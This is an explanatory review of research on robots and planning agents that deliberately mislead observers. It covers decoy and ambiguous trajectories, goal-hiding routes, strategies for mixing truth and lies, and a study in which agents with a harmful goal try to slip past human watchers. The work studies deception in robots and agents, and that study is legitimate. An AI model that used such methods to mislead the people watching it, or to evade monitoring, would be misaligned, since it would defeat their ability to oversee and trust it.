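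Gradient descent finds a path that small changes cannot improve, which may not be the best path overall. The result can depend on where the optimiser starts, and Dragan notes that the efficient path is not always a good starting point. CHOMP showed the same weakness in her tests on ordinary reaches through clutter. Given 20 seconds, it solved about 75 per cent of the problems, while a planner that explores by random sampling solved 90 per cent, though with longer paths. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* presents a planner called DUBIOUS, which also starts from the straight line but replaces gradient descent with a stochastic method called STOMP. STOMP works with costs that have no usable gradient and is less likely to get stuck.

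A decoy planner presumably needs a cap on total cost, like the one in Dragan's legible planner. Without it, the robot could keep swinging further out beyond the decoy, and the model's deception score for the path would keep rising.

### What the optimiser cannot draw

By eye, the optimiser's paths resemble the novices' decoy, switching and ambiguous drawings. The resemblance is weaker for decoys than their 67 per cent share of the novices' paths suggests. Of the novices who drew decoy paths, 71 per cent went over the top of the decoy object, and many circled it first, which some described as hovering. The optimiser takes the shorter route underneath, as the other 29 per cent did. Only about a fifth of all the novices' paths took that route.

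The model also cannot produce the animator's opening move, in which the character lines up with the decoy before heading for it. That path needs a sharp corner, and the elastic band rounds corners off. Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that sudden changes of speed or direction could be useful for deception, and propose trying other ways to measure the distance between paths.

Smoothness may not be the whole explanation. In her thesis, Dragan found that the shape of a legible path depends on how heavily the score weights the early moments. With extreme weighting, the robot signals its goal at the start, which she compares to the animator's strategy. The deceptive objectives of 2015 weight all moments equally, so they do not especially reward signaling the false goal at once.

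The observer formula uses only the robot's current position, so circling the decoy is no more convincing than waiting beside it. Waiting would improve the score, since every moment near the decoy counts. But the robot can wait only if the optimiser bunches many positions together, and the smoothing tends to spread changes along the path.

Most novices wanted the character to move fast at the end, so that it could "dart to the goal" before anyone noticed. Others would have approached slowly to hide the goal, because they thought speed conveys purpose and slowness conveys doubt, as when a lost person wanders. A different distance measure might let the optimiser produce sharper turns, but making a pause look like hesitation would require an observer model in which pauses mean something. Dragan and colleagues leave hovering and pausing to future work.

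### From a disc to an arm

The same method plans deceptive reaches for HERB's right arm, which has seven joints. Each position on the path is a list of seven joint angles, and the cost function sums the squared joint speeds over the movement. The observer model therefore assumes that people expect the whole arm to move efficiently, even though such a movement may not look efficient to someone watching the hand. This assumption is less well supported than it was for the disc, because people disagreed about how they expected HERB to move. Dragan and colleagues note that the cost function could follow the hand or the elbow instead, but leave open whether this would produce different ways of deceiving.

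The optimiser bends the efficient reach towards the wrong bottle while keeping the arm clear of obstacles, and planning takes less than a second. In principle, the robot could also deceive with its fingers. When Dragan included the hand's opening in a legible plan, the robot opened its fingers less than it needed to, to show that it was reaching for the smaller object. If it did the same while reaching for a larger object, it would suggest the wrong target.

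To compare the robot arm with people, Dragan and colleagues used motion capture to record six volunteers reaching deceptively for objects on a table. Three exaggerated the reach towards the other object and changed direction just before touching it. In one recorded reach, the hand went further left than the straight line to the left-hand object, then grazed past that object and took the one on the right. The robot's planned path had a similar shape. One volunteer lined the hand up with the wrong object first, as the animator had done. Another relied more on the torso than on the arm, a cue that a planner for one arm cannot use.

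Dragan and colleagues conclude that the majority matched the model's output, but only three of the six did, and they compared the shapes only by eye. The evidence is stronger that decoys came naturally to people in both settings, since at least five of the six made the hand appear to be going for the wrong object at some point.

The remaining volunteer reached for the wrong object without exaggerating, and explained that in a game an exaggerated reach would make the opponent suspect a trick. The planner cannot take this into account because it assumes an observer who never suspects deception.

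## Misleading routes on maps and before several observers

Unlike a hand reaching across a table, a delivery van has to follow roads. Deceptive path planning means planning a route that hides its destination from an observer. Masters and Sardiña formalised the problem in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), a different work from the 2025 study with almost the same title. In their example, a convoy takes an important person to one of five destinations, and an opponent waits to learn which one before sending an assassin there.

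### When a step counts as deceptive

Masters and Sardiña treat a map as a set of places joined by links, each with a distance. As in the observer model for reaching, the most likely goal is the one for which the remaining distance minus the full distance from the start is lowest, but distances are now measured along the roads. A planner can therefore calculate the goal probabilities for every place on the map before the convoy sets off.

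A step is truthful if the true goal looks more likely than every other candidate, and deceptive otherwise, so a tie counts as deceptive. If all the goals seem equally likely at first, every route begins with a deceptive step and ends with a truthful one. The last deceptive point is the last place on the route where another goal looks at least as likely as the true one. A route is strongly deceptive if every step up to that point is deceptive, and weakly deceptive if an earlier step is truthful.

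Counting deceptive steps is a poor way to compare routes. A route that deceives for 312 steps but then has 200 steps left gives the opponent far more warning than one that deceives for 203 steps and has 10 left. A convoy could circle a decoy goal forever, deceiving at every step without getting closer to its true goal. Masters and Sardiña therefore measure how much closer the traveller has come to the true goal by the last deceptive point, regardless of the distance travelled.

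### Choosing a decoy and a place to turn

A short formula gives the limit on how close to the true goal a route can remain deceptive. Let a be the distance from the start to the true goal, b the distance from the start to a decoy goal, and c the distance between the two goals. On the shortest route between the goals, a point at distance β from the true goal is c − β from the decoy. The observer finds the two equally likely where

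β − a = (c − β) − b, which gives β = (c + a − b) / 2

Once the traveller is closer than β to the true goal, this decoy can no longer look as likely as the true goal, whatever route they took. In the invented layout used earlier, both goals are 5 units from the start and 6 units apart, so β is 3. This matches the earlier result that the robot always has at least 3 units left to travel after the observer starts to favour the true goal.

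The planner calculates β for every possible decoy and picks the one with the smallest value. This is a quick way to choose a decoy, which Dragan and colleagues lacked in 2015, but the choice is based only on how far the deception can last. The decoy with the smallest β is not always the one nearest the true goal. Suppose the invented layout, with its true goal at (3, 4), has decoys at (3, 2) and (0, 8). The decoy at (3, 2) is only 2 units from the true goal but has a β of 1.7. The decoy at (0, 8) is 5 units away but has a β of 1, because a traveller heading for it would plausibly pass close to the true goal.

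The point where the probabilities tie is also a good place to turn towards the true goal. The simplest deceptive route goes all the way to the decoy and then across to the true goal. The formula's observer stays deceived until the traveller reaches that point on the way back, but a person would realise that the decoy was not the destination as soon as the traveller passed it without stopping. Going straight to the point where the probabilities tie and then to the true goal is shorter and may fool a person for longer.

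On a real map, the direct route to the turning point may pass through truthful places, where the true goal looks most likely. Masters and Sardiña tried biasing the route search towards the decoy's side and, separately, removing every truthful place from the search before the turning point. They compared the results on 50 problems from two video-game maps, each with three candidate goals added at random locations. The table gives the share of routes that were deceptive at two moments before the limit beyond which no route can deceive.

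| Route | Average length | Longer than the shortest route by | Deceptive halfway through the stretch | Deceptive near its end (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 215.9 | 0% | 40% | 12% |
| To the decoy, then to the true goal | 375.2 | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Straight to the turning point | 245.2 | 14% | 76% | 74% |
| To the turning point, biased towards the decoy | 245.6 | 14% | 72% | 70% |
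| To the turning point, avoiding truthful places | 248.7 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Avoiding truthful places kept the route deceptive throughout the stretch and added 15 per cent to its length, while visiting the decoy added 74 per cent. The planner took about a thousand times as long to find the route that avoided truthful places, mainly because it calculated the probabilities during the search instead of beforehand. The shortest routes were also deceptive halfway in 40 per cent of the problems, though they were not planned to mislead.

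These figures do not measure how strongly each route misleads. In the invented layout, the route up the middle and the route via the decoy have the same last deceptive point, but the first only leaves the observer undecided, while the second leads the observer to almost rule out the true goal. Masters and Sardiña define measures of this difference but leave their use to future work.

These tests also used a formula as the observer. Masters and Sardiña think it is reasonable to assume that an observer would not be suspicious in a first encounter. They do cite a 2006 pencil-and-paper study in which people drew routes while imagining they were under surveillance. Its researchers identified 38 strategies, including heading straight for a decoy.

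### Planning when moves can go wrong

*Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2022) presents a way to plan deceptive behaviour when actions have uncertain outcomes, as when a van may meet traffic or wind may push a drone off course. It models the environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each action's outcomes. Because the agent cannot be sure where an action will take it, the planner produces a policy, which gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

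The planner needs four inputs:

- The candidate goals, one of which is the true goal.
- The observer's prediction model. This contains the observer's initial beliefs, the cost the observer expects the agent to keep low, and a number α for how much inefficiency the observer expects.
- The type of deception. For a decoy, the cost of a state is the one given earlier for three or more goals, which is low where a single wrong goal looks much more likely than the true one. For ambiguity, it is the sum of the gaps between the probabilities of every pair of goals.
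- A discount factor between 0 and 1, which reduces the cost of states far from the start. At 0.8, a state 10 steps away counts for about a tenth of its full cost, so the agent has more reason to take a long detour.

The prediction model has the same form as the one for reaching, but it considers every route from a state to a goal and gives efficient routes more weight, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa considered only the most efficient route. The prediction still depends only on the start and the current state, so the planner can calculate each state's deception penalty in advance. The problem therefore suits linear programming, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums.

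The unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The planner minimises the total deception cost, which is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the cost of its state. One set of constraints requires the agent to leave each state as often as it enters it, with one extra departure from the start. Another requires it to reach the true goal with the highest probability possible in that environment.

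Some states may have no deception cost, so the agent could loop through them indefinitely without raising the total. To prevent this, Savas and colleagues solve a second linear program that finds the fewest total steps that achieve the same deception cost. The policy comes directly from the solution. For example, if the solution has the agent going left from a state an expected 0.3 times and up 0.1 times, the agent goes left with a probability of 75 per cent whenever it is in that state.

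Linear programming finds the best policy overall for the chosen cost, whereas the gradient method for robot arms may not. The result still depends on α. In one example, when α is low, the observer expects near-perfect efficiency, so the agent only has to stay off the shortest routes to its true goal. As α rises, the agent has to move closer to the decoy to be convincing. At 20 and above, it takes the shortest route to its true goal, because an observer who expects almost random movement learns nothing from it.

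The planner can also account for a deadline. On a map of Manhattan with travel times based on real speed data, Savas and colleagues required an 80 per cent chance of arriving in time. The agent took a shortest route when it had 30 minutes, but headed towards the decoy first when it had 40.

### Testing the routes on people

Savas and colleagues ran online studies comparing the shortest route with routes from three methods: their own, the 2015 gradient method and the simplest 2017 method, which visits the decoy first. Each participant saw the first 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of one route, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The studies covered only decoy routes.

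In the first study, 320 people watched an agent on a 9 by 9 grid with obstacles and two candidate goals. The new method and the decoy-first route both misled people significantly more than the shortest route and the gradient method did. The new method produced about ten times as many wrong guesses as the shortest route and twice as many as the gradient method. It was not clearly more misleading than the decoy-first route, which needs no prediction model. The statistics for the main comparison should be read with some caution because their printed degrees of freedom fit three algorithms and 240 people, not four and 320.

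The second study had four candidate goals and 240 participants. The new method did significantly better than the decoy-first route on every measure. The decoy nearest the true goal lay on the shortest route to it, so the decoy-first route was identical to the shortest one. The new method did not differ significantly from the gradient method in how often people guessed wrongly or how confident they were. It did better than the gradient method only when participants' second most likely goal was also counted, because fewer people who saw the new route named the true goal in either guess.

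The two studies therefore support planning with a prediction model over following a fixed rule, but the advantage over the gradient method varied with the layout. Each method also had only one route on each of two maps. The comparison may understate the performance of the 2017 work. Savas and colleagues describe its rule as visiting the decoy closest to the true goal, although the formula for β also includes the distance from the start. They did not test its lower-cost route that avoids truthful places. Their planner assumes that the agent knows the observer's expected cost and α, and they leave the effect of errors in these to future work.

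### Observers who see only part of the activity

An observer may learn that something happened without learning what. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, give the example of a port that loads a sensitive crate onto a ship and takes in new cargo. The observer knows which crates were there at the start, but the sensors show only that the port loaded or received something. If the port loads the crate before the new cargo arrives, the observer can work out which one it was from the crates that remain, but not if the new cargo arrives first. Both plans are equally efficient and leave the port in the same state.

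This observer keeps a list of every state of the world that fits the observations so far, without calculating probabilities or expecting efficiency. Each new observation shortens or extends the list. A plan is k-ambiguous if the states on the final list satisfy at least k of the candidate goals, and j-legible if they satisfy at most j. A planner can therefore use the same search for an adversary and for a partner, changing only the test for success and the estimate that guides the search. In an example of legibility from a 2018 preprint of the paper, a robot that can build a chair or a table picks up the seat or the back before the legs, because both pieces of furniture have legs. Kulkarni and colleagues also demonstrated both kinds of plan in a cooking task with a physical Fetch robot.

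An adversary might run the same planner on each candidate goal and see which one reproduces the observations. To guard against this, the planner picks k goals at random, including the true one, and picks one of these as a stand-in. It computes the observations that a plan for the stand-in would produce, then finds a plan for the true goal that produces the same ones. Rerunning the planner reveals only the stand-in, which is the true goal with probability 1/k. With k = 3, the adversary would guess correctly at most a third of the time. This limit presumably holds only if the adversary had no earlier reason to favour one of the goals.

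In tests on three standard planning domains, with five candidate goals per problem, plans that kept at least three goals possible were 21 to 28 per cent longer than the shortest plans. Plans that left at most two possible were 15 to 29 per cent longer. Hiding and revealing the goal added about the same length, unlike in the reaching examples, where misleading motion took much more travel. One likely reason is that these observers never see the agent arrive, which also means the goal can stay hidden after the plan has finished. An observer who sees the whole route always learns the goal in the end.

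The planner is slow, however. It took 145 to 248 seconds on average, depending on the domain, compared with 1 to 8 seconds for a shortest plan, and it exceeded the 20-minute limit on 25 of the 150 problems. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the observer receives all the observations only after the plan has finished, so the method does not control what an observer might conclude while the plan is under way. In *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues also develop methods for planning problems in general, and they note that most earlier work concerned paths or motion.

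### Friends and enemies watching together

A footballer may want to fool a defender and signal to a teammate with the same movement. The 2019 framework handles only one kind of observer at a time. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2020), by Kulkarni and colleagues, handles both at once. Their method relies on the friend and the enemy having different sensors, so the same action can give them different information. They score a plan by taking the number of goals the enemy still considers possible, subtracting the number the friend does, and dividing the result by one less than the number of candidate goals. With five candidate goals, a plan gets the maximum score of 1 if the enemy still considers all five possible and the friend considers only the true one possible.

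*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* introduced the planner DUBIOUS in February 2026, applying the idea to continuous movement. Each observer has a visibility region, the part of the environment they can see, and a motive between −1 (fully hostile) and 1 (fully friendly). The planner aims for high legibility to friendly observers and low legibility to hostile ones, giving more weight to observers with stronger motives. It calculates each observer's score from only the part of the path they can see.

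An observer's limited view changes which path is clearest. In a test with one friendly observer, the path that would be most legible to someone who saw everything scored only 0.333 because it spent little time in view. The straight line scored 0.440, and DUBIOUS scored slightly higher, at 0.452.

DUBIOUS can deal with a hostile observer either by moving the robot towards a decoy while it is in view or by penalizing routes through the hostile region so that the robot avoids it. The paper calls avoidance an ambiguous strategy, though the robot is staying out of sight rather than keeping several goals equally likely. In the main two-observer test, the friendly and hostile regions overlapped in front of the goals.

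| Path | Legibility to the friendly observer | Legibility to the hostile observer |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| DUBIOUS, decoy strategy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| DUBIOUS, avoiding the hostile region | 0.540 | 0 |

With the decoy strategy, one path became clearer to the friend and less clear to the enemy, but the enemy did not strongly believe in the chosen decoy. The score for this belief fell from 0.057 on the straight line to 0.021, which the paper attributes to the shorter time in view. Avoidance did better on both counts, but its score of 0 reflects a convention that an observer who sees nothing gives the true goal no probability. Such an observer could still guess, and with three equally likely goals would be right one time in three.

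The result also depended on the friend seeing things the enemy could not. In another test, a friendly observer with a motive of 1 could see only part of the area visible to a mildly hostile observer with a motive of −0.25, so the enemy saw every movement the friend saw. Compared with a straight line, DUBIOUS lowered legibility to the enemy from 0.442 to 0.400, but also lowered it to the friend from 0.431 to 0.390. Weighting the friend's legibility and the enemy's illegibility (1 minus legibility) by the size of each motive gives the straight line 0.57 and the DUBIOUS path 0.54, so the straight line better met the planner's own stated aim. One possible reason is that DUBIOUS optimises a point-by-point cost, averaged over the observers who can see the robot, which is not quite the same as the overall aim.

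A decoy was more effective when the goals lay in opposite directions. For several moments in the middle of the path, the observer model assigned a probability near 1 to the wrong goal, and legibility fell from 0.676 to 0.234. This fits the earlier finding that goals far apart allow stronger deception but require a longer detour.

DUBIOUS has run only in simulation, in a flat environment without obstacles. The planner needs every observer's position, field of view and motive in advance, and these cannot change while the robot moves. It cannot adapt to observers who learn from earlier tricks. Its settings need tuning by hand, and more computation does not always help. In a test with a friendly observer, the paths became increasingly extreme between 80 and 1,000 rounds of optimisation, much as Dragan and Srinivasa's legible paths did without a limit on how inefficient they could be. No people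 watched the paths, so the scores come from the same observer model that the planner uses to choose them.

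## Experiments on whether people are misled

An observer model predicts that a path will mislead people, and Dragan and colleagues tested this prediction in three online studies for their 2015 paper. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each watched only one video clip of a robot moving towards one of two goals, so nobody could learn from an earlier trick. The clip stopped partway, and the participant named the goal they thought the robot was heading for and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale.

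### Wrong answers and false beliefs

The studies used two measures. Incorrectness is the share of people who name the wrong goal. False confidence is a person's confidence rating, counted as positive if their answer is wrong and negative if it is right. It ranges from −7 for someone certain of the true goal to 7 for someone certain of the decoy.

With two possible goals, people who have no idea where the robot is going still pick the right one half the time, so the share of wrong answers alone doesn't show how many people the robot misled. Suppose 80 of 100 people name the wrong goal. If the other 20 recognised the true goal, the robot misled 80 people. If nobody recognised it, the robot misled only 60, and the other 40 guessed, half of them wrongly. If 50 of 100 people name the wrong goal, the robot could have misled 50 people or none.

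Dragan and colleagues mainly tested whether a path produced more wrong answers than a straight line to the true goal. A path can do that just by leaving people unsure. Measuring false confidence helps separate belief from guesswork, but averaging it can hide the difference. Ten people who are certain of the decoy and ten who are certain of the true goal average zero, the same as twenty hesitant guessers who split evenly.

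### The planner against a novice and an animator

The first of the three studies compared four paths for a disc moving to its goal on a screen. One was the path novices drew most often, which goes over the top of the decoy and hovers there. The others were the animator's path, the planner's decoy path and the straight line. All four took the same time, and the drawn paths kept the speed changes their designers had asked for.

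Each clip stopped at one of three moments. The early stop came just after the animator's disc had lined up with the decoy, the middle stop when the novice's disc had begun to hover, and the late stop after every disc had started towards the true goal. This gave 12 combinations of path and moment, with about 20 people for each. Dragan and colleagues recruited 240 people and kept the 234 who answered a control question correctly.

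Each deceptive path misled significantly more people than the straight line did across the three moments combined. All three deceptive paths worked very well in the middle clips, when the disc had been moving steadily towards the decoy. The animator's path worked less well than the other two in the early clips, because some people took its opening move as a sign that the disc was going to the true goal. They wrote that it seemed to be "veering back to the right".

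In the late clips, 65 per cent of those who saw the planner's path named the true goal, and the path was no longer significantly more deceptive than the straight line. In a group of 20, that is 13 correct answers. Twenty people guessing by coin toss would get at least that many right about 13 per cent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that people had recognised the goal and no evidence that they still believed in the decoy.

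The novice's path misled viewers most effectively at the end. Viewers described the disc as hovering, the same word its designer had used. The observer formula gives circling no special weight, so circling seems to mislead people in a way the model does not capture. The study cannot confirm this, because the novice's path also differed from the others in route and timing.

Dragan and colleagues conclude that the planner performs almost as well as the animator. The measured difference was very small, but their equivalence test did not quite rule out a difference larger than 0.1 on the incorrectness scale, or ten percentage points (p = .07, just above the usual threshold of .05).

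### Ranking the three strategies

The next study compared the planner's decoy, ambiguous and switching paths at six evenly spaced moments. Dragan and colleagues recruited 360 people and kept 313, or about 17 for each combination of path and moment. They excluded 13 per cent of participants based on a control question, compared with 2.5 per cent in the previous study, and gave no reason for the increase.

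The decoy path produced the most wrong answers, followed by the ambiguous path and then the switching path. All three differed significantly from one another. The pattern over time also resembled the model's prediction. The share of correct answers fell as the decoy path went on, rose and fell along the switching path, and stayed closer to half along the ambiguous one.

The sizes of the effects matched the model's predictions less well. The decoy and ambiguous paths misled people more than the model predicted, and the switching path misled them less. Dragan and colleagues suggest that the choice of six moments may explain the switching result, since the score of a path that alternates between goals depends on where the clip stops.

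Participants' comments suggest another explanation. Some who saw the switching path judged by the disc's last movement, while others chose the side where it had spent more time. The observer formula ignores the route taken, so it cannot represent either habit.

In their comments on the ambiguous path, many people said they were unsure, as the planner intended, but a large number were very confident that the disc was "clearly" heading for one of the goals when it was moving straight up the middle. About half of these confident viewers would be right by luck, so a success rate near 50 per cent doesn't show how many viewers were confident and how many knew they were guessing. The planner also can't control which goal the confident viewers settle on.

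### A real arm

The third study used the physical arm of the robot HERB and two bottles. Dragan and colleagues showed 120 people either the planned deceptive reach or the efficient one, stopped at one of three moments. The deceptive reach produced many more wrong answers, F(1,117) = 150.81. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and a value this large is very unlikely to arise by chance. By the standard conversion, the choice of reach accounts for about 56 per cent of the variation in answers, once the effect of when the reach was stopped is set aside. That is far more than the 2 per cent in Dragan and Srinivasa's study of legible paths, but the tasks differed. A difference is easier to detect when one reach points the wrong way and the other the right way than when both point the right way.

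The clip's stopping point had no significant effect, unlike in the disc study. The paper attributes the errors to the principle of rational action, and participants' comments are consistent with this. People who chose the wrong bottle wrote that the arm's first movement "seemed like an inefficient motion" for a robot reaching for the other one. Some reasoned from their own bodies, saying they would have gone for that bottle themselves.

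Some viewers also explained away the turn towards the true goal. One thought a jerk to the side was only the arm adjusting before it moved the other way. Another thought the robot was "just trying to get the correct angle and hand opening". The observer formula would switch to the true goal at this point, but these viewers kept their first guess. This helps a deceptive robot, which can turn back later than the model would predict, though the paper doesn't report how many people reasoned this way.

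People can also be harder to deceive when they are unfamiliar with the robot's body. A few chose the true goal from the start, but for mistaken reasons. One argued that the arm had moved far enough forward to swing round and reach the bottle. These people count as not deceived under the incorrectness score, although they had misunderstood how the arm works.

Most participants said they had judged by the direction of the movement and how close it came to a bottle. A few mentioned the hand's orientation, the robot's gaze or its elbow.

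### What the clips leave out

Together, the three studies are good evidence that a planned decoy path can give people a false belief while the robot is still approaching the decoy. The best single comparison with the 50 per cent line comes from the first round of a later study in the same paper, in which everyone who saw a decoy path up to its midpoint guessed wrongly.

The studies gave the robot favourable conditions, however. Nobody warned the participants that the robot might mislead them, which suits a planner that assumes an unsuspecting observer. The paper mentions no reward for a correct answer, so people had little reason to look for a trick. Participants also judged a frozen moment on a screen. A person sitting across the table can see depth, lean to one side and change their mind as the arm moves, but has to act before the arm arrives. It is unclear whether these differences would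 make people easier or harder to fool.

Each study also tested only one path per strategy. The ranking of decoy, ambiguous and switching paths comes from a single scene with two goals, and the switching path might have ranked differently on another schedule. The route studies by Savas and colleagues covered more layouts but also relied on people's guesses about partial routes.

Researchers have since tested feinting robots on people, but not always to learn what people believe about the robot's goal. For a live handover in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, the team recruited 91 people without telling them about the tricks. Participants rated the teasing handover as more deceptive than a direct one, but they knew throughout what the robot was holding and who it was for, so the study measured impressions instead of wrong guesses. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction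 Feedback* (2025), people supervised a robot that placed shapes into holes. In one condition, the robot first moved towards holes it did not plan to use. The experiment examined how people corrected the robot, which is closer to a working situation than answering questions about a video clip.

### Following belief throughout a movement

A single guess at one moment misses most of what happens during a movement. Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2019), in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, make this criticism of the 2015 studies and add that a guess between two goals has a 50 per cent chance of being right anyway. They had 60 students watch a simulated mobile robot and move a slider between the two targets for as long as the robot was moving. Their error measure is

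error = (1/τ) ∫ | T − μ(t) | dt

where τ is the duration, T is the true target (0 or 1) and μ(t) is the slider's position at time t. An error of 0 means that the slider stayed at the true target throughout, and an error of 1 that it stayed at the wrong one. They leave out the first and last 5 per cent of the movement, when people are either guessing blindly or watching the robot arrive.

The slider can show that someone is undecided at a given moment, which a forced choice cannot. The average loses this information, as the legibility score does, because steady doubt and a change of mind can both give 0.5. Ayub and colleagues therefore add a second measure, confusion, based on how much people move the slider after their first choice, with more weight on late movements. They were mainly interested in robots that deceive the same person many times.

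### Observers who expect a trick

The 2021 paper *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* tested people who knew that the agent might be hiding its destination. The 69 participants saw the first 25, 50 or 75 per cent of routes on maps with three or five possible destinations, and estimated how likely each destination was. Some agents were honest and took the best route. Others chose moves that kept several destinations plausible, or mixed good moves with moves that didn't make sense for any destination.

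After a quarter of the route, participants' accuracy was close to random, even for the honest agent. After three quarters, the deceptive agents still misled them, although a formula that does not account for deception had already begun to favour the true destination. Participants did worse than the formula overall, so the warning did not make them good at detecting deception. The paper also reports that participants treated the honest agent as deceptive early on, presumably because they expected to be misled.

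That last finding may partly result from the measure, which compares the true destination with whichever wrong one received the highest estimate. If someone assigns 50, 30 and 20 per cent to three destinations at random, the true destination gets 33 per cent on average and the higher of the two wrong ones gets 43, so random answers look like distrust. The study also had no group without a warning, so the warning's effect can't be measured. Participants received US$4 for the whole task, and the paper lists the weak incentive as a limitation.

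In the most recent test, reported in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (2026), Masters, Gallagher and colleagues showed 30 people 15 clips each, set in a warehouse, a hospital and a delivery network. They told participants that the agents knew they were being watched and that some might be trying to steal boxes, sabotage a scanner or assemble an explosive. Participants could press a button to mark an agent as suspicious, then another to stop it, or a third to declare it safe.

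The deceptive agent went halfway to its dangerous goal, then headed straight for a random place as if that were its goal. It repeated this until it came within the distance at which the dangerous goal inevitably looks the most likely. Masters and colleagues call the method shoe-tying, after the film detective who stops to tie a shoelace while following a suspect. The table compares it with the other behaviours.

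| Behaviour | Marked suspicious | Stopped | Average steps before the suspicious mark | Steps left to the nearest dangerous goal at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route to a safe goal | 23% | 13% | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Direct route to a dangerous goal | 92% | 81% | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Deceptive detours | 88% | 79% | 30.2 | 11.6 |
| Ambiguous between a dangerous and a safe goal | 85% | 74% | 23.9 | 11.3 |
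| Loitering near a dangerous goal | 87% | 82% | 22.3 | 14.6 |

Deception gave the agent more time and about three more steps of progress, but barely improved its chance of getting through. Participants stopped it in 79 per cent of trials, compared with 81 per cent for an agent that did not try to hide. They declared the deceptive agent safe in only 12 per cent of trials, but their vigilance also led them to mark nearly a quarter of the harmless agents as suspicious.

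Some of the delay occurs because a route with detours is longer. Masters and colleagues report that the differences remained when they scaled the number of steps by the length of the plan. A later analysis in the same paper, which also adjusts for length, gives an F of 7.67 for the effect of behaviour with a p-value of .687. These numbers are incompatible, so one is presumably a misprint. If the p-value is correct, the delay largely disappears after the adjustment.

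## What happens when the deception is repeated

The participants in these experiments had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Most saw a single clip, and the people who watched 15 clips for Masters and colleagues never found out what each agent had really been doing. An opponent in a game, or a thief who watches the same delivery van every week, sees the outcome each time and can use that knowledge the next time.

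Dragan and colleagues argue that with two candidate goals, a robot that always uses the decoy strategy defeats itself against an observer who has noticed the habit. If the robot always reaches first toward the bottle it will not take, the observer can guess the other one. The feint may then reveal the goal better than a straight reach would, because it points so clearly to one side.

### How suspicion changes the meaning of a feint

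The invented layout used earlier shows how much suspicion this takes, with figures calculated from the layout rather than measured. An unsuspecting observer gave the true goal B a probability of 0.02 after the robot swung towards the decoy goal A, and 0.98 at the mirror-image position.

If a lying robot again imitates an honest one heading for the other goal, a watcher who gives deception a probability of d estimates, at the position near A,

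P(B) = (1 − d) × 0.02 + d × 0.98 = 0.02 + 0.96d

| Probability the watcher gives to deception (d) | Probability of B after a swing towards A | Probability of B after a swing towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A watcher who expects a lie one time in five still falls for the feint, but one who expects a lie more than half the time (d > 0.5) takes the feint as evidence of the robot's real goal. Suspicion affects honest movement just as much, so a robot that people expect to lie half the time can't show them its goal by swinging towards it.

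The more firmly the watcher held their first opinion, the more slowly d rises. For example, a watcher might start at d = 0.1 and then count lies. If that first opinion weighs as much as ten earlier encounters, one of them a lie, d reaches 0.5 after eight lies in a row. If it weighs as much as two encounters, d reaches 0.4 after one lie and 0.55 after two.

### Truth or lie as a game

To find a better policy than constant lying, Dragan and colleagues treat each encounter as a round of a game. The robot signals either its true goal, by moving legibly, or the decoy. The watcher either trusts the signal or picks the other goal. The watcher gains 1 for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one, and the robot gets the opposite, so the game is zero-sum.

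| Watcher's gain | Robot signals the true goal | Robot signals the decoy goal |
|---|---|---|
| Watcher trusts the signal | 1 | −1 |
| Watcher distrusts the signal | −1 | 1 |

If the robot lies with probability q, a watcher who trusts it gains (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q per round on average, and one who distrusts it gains 2q − 1. Unless q is 0.5, one of these is positive and the watcher can choose it, so the robot should lie half the time. By the same reasoning, the watcher should trust the robot half the time. Game theorists call this game matching pennies.

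The lies also have to come at random. A robot that strictly alternated between truth and lies would also lie half the time, but a watcher could learn the pattern and then always guess correctly.

This policy of mixing truth and lies guarantees only that the watcher will be wrong half the time. A perfectly ambiguous path achieves the same, since it gives no information about the robot's goal. Mixing can do better than ambiguity only against people who trust the signals more often than they should.

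The answer of one half applies only to two goals. Suppose there are n equally likely goals and a lying robot picks its decoy at random from the wrong ones. Its signals carry no information if it signals every goal equally often whatever its real goal, which means lying with probability (n − 1)/n, or 80 per cent of the time with five goals. Always lying would also give away much less than it does with two goals. With five goals, the watcher could rule out only the signalled one and would then guess right one time in four instead of one in five. This protection disappears if the robot chooses its decoy by a fixed rule, because a watcher who works out the rule can reverse it.

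The game also ignores the extra distance a lie requires. Suppose that distance lowers the robot's score by k for each lie, on the same scale as the gains and losses. At equilibrium, the point where neither side can do better by changing its policy alone, the robot still lies half the time, because at that rate the watcher does equally well by trusting or doubting it. But the watcher can trust the robot more often, with probability (2 + k)/4, because the extra distance already discourages lying. If k is 0.4, that is 60 per cent of the time.

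*Deceptive Path Planning* analyses a richer game, in which an attacker moves towards a secret goal while a defender decides where to send resources. At equilibrium, the attacker randomly mixes shortest paths with longer ones to manipulate what the defender believes without adding too much travel. The defender's strategy is simple and depends only on the current state of the game. In numerical experiments, these strategies had advantages over existing methods that optimise for one side alone.

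### Six rounds with the same robot

Dragan and colleagues tested their game's prediction in the last of their 2015 studies. They recruited 60 people online and kept the 51 who answered a control question correctly, which left about 17 for each of three strategies. One group saw a decoy path every time, and another saw an ambiguous path every time. The third saw the mixed strategy, which began with a decoy path, because people don't expect deception at first, and then chose at random between decoy and legible paths.

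Each participant played six rounds, with a different arrangement of start and goals in every round. The disc stopped at the midpoint of its path, and the participant guessed its goal and rated their confidence. They then watched the rest of the movement, so they always learned whether the disc had misled them.

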